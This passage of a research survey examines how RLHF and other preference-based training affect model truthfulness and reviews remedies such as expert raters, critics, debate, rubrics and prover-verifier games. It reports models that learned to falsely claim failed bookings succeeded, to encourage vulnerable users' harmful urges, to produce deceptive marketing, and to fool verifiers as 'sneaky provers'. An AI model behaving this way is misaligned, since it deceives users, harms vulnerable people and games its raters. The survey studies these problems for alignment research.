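| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
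| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The paper's abstract presents these changes as relative increases, which makes them look larger. For example, "188.6% more disinformation" refers to a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

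Falsehoods became more common in five of the six rows, even though the models were told to stay truthful. In one case, a phone-style sales pitch for a watch case gained a "soft and flexible silicone material" that the product description didn't mention. But such errors can't account for most of the additional wins. Llama's pitches won about six more contests per hundred than an even split would give, while GPT-4o flagged misrepresentations in only 0.3 more pitches per hundred.

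El and Zou checked one result by asking people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This was close to its win rate with the simulated audience, so the gain in appeal carried over to real readers. The test didn't measure whether misleading descriptions accounted for the preference.

### Users who rate one conversation

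In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each rating applied to a single conversation, so the ratings weren't pairwise comparisons.

In one task, a user asks the model to book a ticket, and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, ignore the error, or talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

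Lang and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of behaviour when a rater can't see a failure. Showing the user two replies might not have helped, because someone who can't see the error would presumably choose a reply that says the booking is confirmed over one that says it failed.

In another task, simulated users described harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs, and some of them rewarded the model for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. The researchers had included clues in the descriptions of the vulnerable users, such as signs of gullibility, so real users might be harder to tell apart. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. An average over all users could similarly hide a loss of honesty towards a few.

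### Whether access to the facts explains the difference

These experiments differ in what the judges could check and in what the researchers asked of them.

| Study | Judges | What they did | Access to the facts | Truthfulness after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | People | Ranked answers | Had the source text for some tasks | Rose on several measures |
| Liang and colleagues (*RLHS*) | Simulated | Picked the better chat | None | Fell |
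| The same, judged after the outcome | Simulated | Picked the better chat | Knew whether the product was suitable | Rose |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | People | Reported their own opinion | Had no sources supplied | Fell slightly |
| El and Zou | Simulated | Chose a message | None | Fell in five of six cases |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated | Rated one conversation | Couldn't see booking errors | Fell in the booking task |

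The two versions of the shopping experiment give the clearest evidence that access to information matters, because both used the same judge, the same task and pairwise comparisons. Telling the customer the outcome before the comparison turned a large average loss into a small gain. Chandna and colleagues' rerun also supports this, since accuracy rose once the policy and the reward model had the whole story, but the rerun changed other things too.

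Access to sources doesn't explain everything. Llama's social media posts became more accurate even though its audience never saw the news articles. A judge who can't check claims doesn't necessarily reward false ones, but also doesn't discourage false claims that are appealing. And if Hackenburg and colleagues had given their participants better sources, the model would still have been rewarded for winning the argument.

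The starting model could also partly explain the contrast. GPT-3 had never learned to answer questions, so many of its errors were probably easy for contractors to spot and for training to remove. The Llama models used by El and Zou and by Williams and colleagues had already learned to follow instructions, which left fewer easy improvements in accuracy.

Raters' ability to check answers also varies between prompts within the same training run. A contractor can check a summary against the article but may have no quick way to check advice about a rare illness. Training on both could make a model more accurate where raters can check and more misleading where they can't. InstructGPT's halved rate of invention was measured on tasks with a source text, so we can't tell from it how the rate changed on tasks where contractors had no text to check against.

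## Trials of other ways to collect and use judgements

Training on comparisons does less harm to truthfulness when raters have access to the facts. Developers can improve that access by hiring better-informed raters, showing raters the right answer or helping them check answers. They can also change what a reward model learns from raters' choices, or do without raters where a program can check the answer. Most trials of these remedies measured how well people or reward models judged answers, and only a few also tested whether a trained model gave more correct answers.

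### Experts with more time

Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, for *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023). Each expert read a question from a Reddit forum and two answers to it, chose the better answer and wrote a paragraph explaining the choice. People had written both answers in some pairs, and GPT-3 had written one of the two in others. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, whereas Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of outputs.

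The researchers compared 50 of these explanations with 50 by crowdworkers from an earlier project, WebGPT. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of theirs and crowdworkers in 20. Completeness was a deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. Conciseness and specific detail were deciding factors far more often for crowdworkers than for experts. One expert faulted an answer for claiming that blood thinners break down clots, an error that a lay reader could easily have missed.

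However, both groups most often decided by how easy an answer was to follow. That is reasonable when the person asking wants a simple explanation, but it can also favour fluent wrong answers. Judging by completeness can mislead too. An expert comparing two answers to why people go bald on top preferred GPT-3's because it gave an environmental cause as well as a hormonal one. The same expert then noted that 95% of cases are a genetic form of baldness, and that neither answer had mentioned genes.

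These counts don't show that experts choose correct answers more often. Xu and colleagues had no gold labels, the two groups judged different questions, and people's explanations can be a poor guide to their choices, as Wu's choice-blindness experiment showed. In Wu and Aji's more direct comparison, experts did better than crowdworkers on major errors but not on minor ones.

Experts are also slow. One expert judgement for each of the roughly 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data would have taken between 8,000 and 16,500 hours. At the $3.25 per judgement that Xu and colleagues paid, the total would have been about $107,000. That is $6.50 to $13 an hour, which few lawyers or doctors would accept.

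Experts also disagree on what makes an answer better. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 people with at least a master's degree compare research reports written by AI systems. Three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life, which is what we would expect if many disagreements were about taste.

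### Showing raters the right answer

In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol that shows raters a question, its reference answer and two anonymous responses, so they don't need expertise to find an error. Raters first judge correctness and how each response handled any hint in the prompt. They consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the responses are tied on both. For the question about 1,001, the rater would see "not prime" beside the two responses, and the wrong one's tidy bullets wouldn't count in its favour.

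Raters using this protocol judged 1,500 pairs. They called 36.5% of them ties and marked another 8.3% as both bad or impossible to judge, so about 55% of pairs had a winner. Their verdicts matched 94.9% of the time with those of an automatic scorer that compared each final answer with the reference.

Sun and colleagues used these verdicts to check the automatic scorer, not to train a model, so the protocol's effect on training is unknown. The high agreement between the verdicts and the scorer also shows the protocol's main limitation, which is that a program can do nearly the same job for almost nothing when a question has a short reference answer. The protocol would be more useful for long answers, where a person can compare an explanation with a reference but simple matching can't. Somebody would still have to write the references, and a rater might penalize a correct answer for differing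 from the reference. The audit also had no group of raters who worked without the reference or the rule about style, so it can't show how much either one helped.

In the same paper, the researchers do train models on preference pairs, but the winner in each pair is the response with the right final answer, regardless of what a reader might think of it. They wanted models to resist misleading hints in a prompt, such as a false answer key. Even GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 96.0% without hints to 86.1% with misleading ones. They first trained Llama 3.2 3B only on prompts with misleading hints, preferring a correct response to one that had followed the hint. Its accuracy with misleading hints rose from 54.4% to 63.3%, but its accuracy with correct hints fell from 78.5% to 56.4%, apparently because it had learned to distrust hints in general.

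They then used the same response pairs with equal numbers of four kinds of prompt: no hint, a misleading hint, a correct hint and irrelevant text. Accuracy with misleading hints rose almost as much as before, to 63.1%, and accuracy with correct hints rose slightly, to 80.0%.

Fluency may need the same treatment. If the fluent answer is wrong in every corrective pair a developer adds, the model may learn to write badly. The dataset would also need pairs in which a fluent correct answer beats a clumsy wrong one.

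### Critics that point out errors

Most prompts have no reference answer, but another model may be able to find the error. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to comment on problems in programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs and described each one. They then rated several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers used these ratings to train the critic with RLHF.

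Contractors also reviewed programs themselves, for comparison with the models. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per program. The models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. According to McAleese and colleagues, contractors wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the libraries a program used. Contractors preferred the model's critique to a person's 63% of the time when the errors were ChatGPT's own rather than inserted ones.

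The critics also raised many more false alarms than people did, either by describing bugs that weren't there or by complaining about trivial matters. Critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a real bug and more likely to contain a false one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than unaided contractors.

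False alarms could cancel the benefit. In the worked example, suppose a critic raises a rater's chance of finding the error from 30% to 50%, which lowers the wrong answer's share of wins from 56% to 40%. Suppose it also convinces the rater 20% of the time that the correct answer contains a bug, independently of whether the rater finds the real error. If raters go by impression whenever they suspect both answers or neither, the wrong answer wins 50% of comparisons, and training leaves the error rate unchanged. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance between caught errors and false alarms would be best for training.

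They also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The gap suggests that raters miss many errors, but the first group included only answers the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed critiques that reported problems that weren't real.

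The researchers didn't train a policy on labels that raters produced with a critic's help, because it would have been too expensive. They assume that catching more bugs would produce a better policy. They also warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own, which a policy could learn to exploit.

Their training of the critic offers some evidence that showing raters the facts improves the result. Contractors agreed more about critiques when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests, and the researchers suspect that lower agreement produced a worse reward model. The two kinds of training data also differed in how many serious bugs they contained, so the descriptions may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result fits the experiment by Liang and colleagues in which simulated customers who knew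 the outcome trained a more helpful chatbot.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers often compare this with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether or not it is right. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task were much like a judge in consultancy, since they saw one argument and no rebuttal.

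*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the early trials. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates between people didn't make human judges more accurate when the judges had limited time. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) optimized models purely for persuasiveness, without using correct answers, and found that these models helped both people and weaker models to judge. As McAleese and colleagues put it, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

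That finding looks like the opposite of Wen and colleagues' result, although both studies used questions about the QuALITY stories. A likely reason is that a persuasive adviser with an opponent has to answer the opponent's objections, which is easier when defending a true answer. But the studies also differed in other ways. The arguments in the debate trials consisted mainly of verified quotations, whereas Wen and colleagues' model could invent evidence.

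Pairwise comparison has some of debate's advantages, because a rater who reads both answers about 1,001 sees the factorization 7 × 143. But two answers drawn from the same policy may share an error, and neither is written to expose the other's mistakes. Debate also depends on someone arguing for the right answer, which the trials ensured by using multiple-choice questions about stories the judges hadn't read. A request for medical advice doesn't come with a pair of options that is guaranteed to include the correct answer.

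### Rubrics learned from preferences

The remaining remedies for preference data keep raters' choices as they are and change how a model learns from them. Lv and colleagues used their experts' choices to train a model that writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, for each research question. A language model then scores a report from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the weighted average is the report's score. During training, the rubric writer earned a reward when its rubric gave a higher score to the report most of the experts had preferred.

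Scoring with the trained writer's rubrics identified the preferred report in 65.7% of new pairs, compared with 60.8% for rubrics by GPT-5 and 48.8% for a general rubric written by people, which is no better than guessing. Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper limit, but it is one only if the experts disagreed because some pairs were evenly matched. If instead each expert independently had an 83% chance of picking the more popular report in any pair, two experts would agree on about 72% of pairs, but a rubric that always favoured the more popular report would match the majority of three experts on 92%.

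When these rubrics supplied the reward for training an AI research agent, its score on a public benchmark rose from 41.8 to 49.3. GPT-5's rubrics raised it only to 43.4. On this benchmark, language models grade reports on comprehensiveness, depth, readability and whether they follow instructions. The trial therefore shows that the reports improved on these criteria, as judged by language models, but not whether they contained fewer errors.

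The preference data probably contained little information about errors to use in the rubrics anyway, because reviewers had removed reports with evident factual mistakes before the experts saw the rest. This made the comparisons harder and more informative about quality, but it left few pairs in which a mistake decided the result.

Rubrics do have the practical advantage that developers can read them. Developers can easily spot and delete a criterion that rewards bullet points, and they can add one that requires support for every claim. But a language model then has to apply that criterion, and it may be no better than a hurried rater at noticing that a citation doesn't support a sentence. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) compared automatic measures with human judgements of 2,079 long answers and found that style and length biased the automatic measures.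 Evaluating finer-grained aspects reduced the problem for only some measures.

### Reward models supervised on their reasons

Lai and colleagues found that generative reward models often reach the right verdict for unsound reasons, and tried to correct this through training. Ordinary training gives a reward model a score of 1 for choosing the answer that matches the label and 0 otherwise. Their method, R-Align, gives a 1 only if the choice matches the label and a second language model finds that the reward model's reasons match a reference explanation.

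R-Align barely affected accuracy. On one human-preference test, a 14-billion-parameter reward model matched 75.5% of the labels after ordinary training and 76.3% after R-Align. But 46.9% of its correct verdicts had unsound reasons after ordinary training, compared with 29.2% after R-Align. The figure was 40.0% before either kind of training, so teaching the model to match labels had made its reasons worse.

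The researchers then used each reward model to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, on prompts from Arena. The table shows average scores on four tests with right answers (two of mathematics, one of science and one of programming) and three tests of general chat ability.

| Reward model | Mathematics, science and code | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 64.2 | 47.4 |
| 8 billion parameters, no extra training | 62.8 | 59.6 |
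| 8 billion, trained on labels | 59.5 | 64.1 |
| 8 billion, R-Align | 62.5 | 66.8 |
| 14 billion parameters, no extra training | 62.6 | 64.4 |
| 14 billion, trained on labels | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| 14 billion, R-Align | 63.4 | 69.5 |

Every reward model improved chat scores by at least 12 points and slightly lowered the average on questions with right answers. That average fell less with R-Align than with training on labels, but it still fell. Some of the differences in the middle column are small enough to be due to chance, especially since each mathematics test has only 30 problems. The result is good evidence that the model got better at chat, but only weak evidence that its answers became more correct.

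The reference explanations are also not fully independent of the raters' choices. For datasets that contained only labels, Gemini 3 Pro was shown which answer had won and wrote a reason for it. If raters had chosen the bulleted answer about 1,001, Gemini would have had to explain why that answer was better, and R-Align would then train the reward model to repeat the explanation. For the dataset that came with annotators' comments, Gemini combined those comments, which keeps the reasons closer to what people noticed. In both cases the policy inherits some of Gemini's judgement, including any preference for fluent answers.

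### Taking length and format out of the reward

A developer can instead estimate how much a presentation feature adds to the reward and subtract it, much as style control does for a ranking. This doesn't help anyone find errors, but it could still make a large difference. In the worked example, 80% of raters who miss the error prefer the fluent answer. If that share fell below about 71%, the correct answer would usually win.

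That works only if the subtracted feature is the one that swayed the raters. Words and bullets are easy to count, but the bulleted answer about 1,001 won partly because it appeared to give reasons. Removing the bullets would leave the same misleading argument in a paragraph.

Subtracting too much causes the opposite error. If the correction turned an 80% preference for fluent answers into a 20% one, a clumsy wrong answer would beat a fluent correct one 56% of the time. Penalizing length is particularly risky because the correction, like style control, doesn't distinguish padding from a fuller explanation.

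Tests of this remedy need gold labels for correctness, because shorter answers with fewer lists show only that the style changed. Lai and colleagues included length control in training, but they compared reward models, so their results don't show how length control affected correctness.

### Training for answers that people can check

Developers could train a model to write answers that raters can easily check in the limited time they have. Kirchner and colleagues, who call this property legibility, tested the approach in 2024 on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, using models from the GPT-4 family.

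They first trained a model with correctness as the only goal. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on, particularly on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

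To keep solutions legible, the researchers adapted an earlier idea called a prover–verifier game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. The prover should convince the verifier with correct solutions when it plays the helpful prover, and with wrong ones when it plays the sneaky prover. The sneaky prover's ideal output resembles the bulleted answer about 1,001.

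In each round, the verifier first trains on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, learning to score the correct one higher. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as a reward model, but the labels come from the known answers. The prover then trains against this verifier, with its role assigned at random for each problem. A solution that scores no higher than the average for that problem earns −1. If it scores above the average, the prover gains the difference when the solution's correctness fits the role and loses it otherwise. When the helpful prover makes a convincing mistake, its penalty therefore grows with the verifier's score.

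The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's training data for the next round. Both models restart from their original state, so only the data changes. Over several rounds, the verifier trains on more of the tricks that fooled its predecessors, and the sneaky prover needs more training to find new ones. The aim, which real models can only approximate, is a pair of models in which the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and no prover of the same kind can get it to accept a wrong one (soundness).

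By the end of training, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the starting model, even though the prover solved many more problems. It solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". They were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check, since the training had used no human judgements.

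The method also produced a model, the sneaky prover, that is good at deceiving people. Contractors became worse at spotting its errors as the rounds went on, though the researchers say this part of the human study had design flaws. Training worked when the verifier was about a thousandth the size of the prover, but became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller still. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

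The method needs known answers to label the verifier's examples and to determine whether the prover has played its role. Grade-school mathematics is far easier than the work current models do, and a person can check only a short solution in 45 seconds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid losing accuracy when trained for legibility by working out its answer in one text and writing a separate proof for readers.

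### Verifiable rewards and their limits

When a program checks the answer, a policy can't earn more reward by impressing a rater, but it can still be rewarded for errors the program doesn't check. A checker that looks only at the final yes or no would give full marks to an answer that correctly says 1,001 is not prime but wrongly explains that it is divisible by 3. A policy that guessed between yes and no would earn half the available reward on average. Tests of generated code have a similar weakness, because code that passes them can fail on other inputs, as happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing only two tests.

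Such a reward also gives no credit for clarity, which explains how Kirchner and colleagues' model could become both more accurate and less intelligible. The preference that lets fluent errors win also pushes models to write answers that people can follow. The experts and crowdworkers in Xu and colleagues' study both treated this as the most decisive quality of a long answer. A developer who removes raters from training has to encourage clarity in another way, such as with a small verifier, or bring raters back to judge the wording.

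Combining the two kinds of reward works best when an answer has one part that a program can check and another that matters only to readers. Many answers don't divide that way. A program could check the dates and figures in a research report, but a person has to judge whether the evidence supports its conclusion. Lv and colleagues used experts' preferences because they had no verifiable reward for such reports, and Lai and colleagues still regard RLHF as indispensable where answers can't be verified.

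With the question about baldness, for example, a program could confirm that an answer mentions genes, but it couldn't easily determine how much weight to give each cause, which details a lay reader needs, or whether a tidy account of two causes misleads the reader about the main one.
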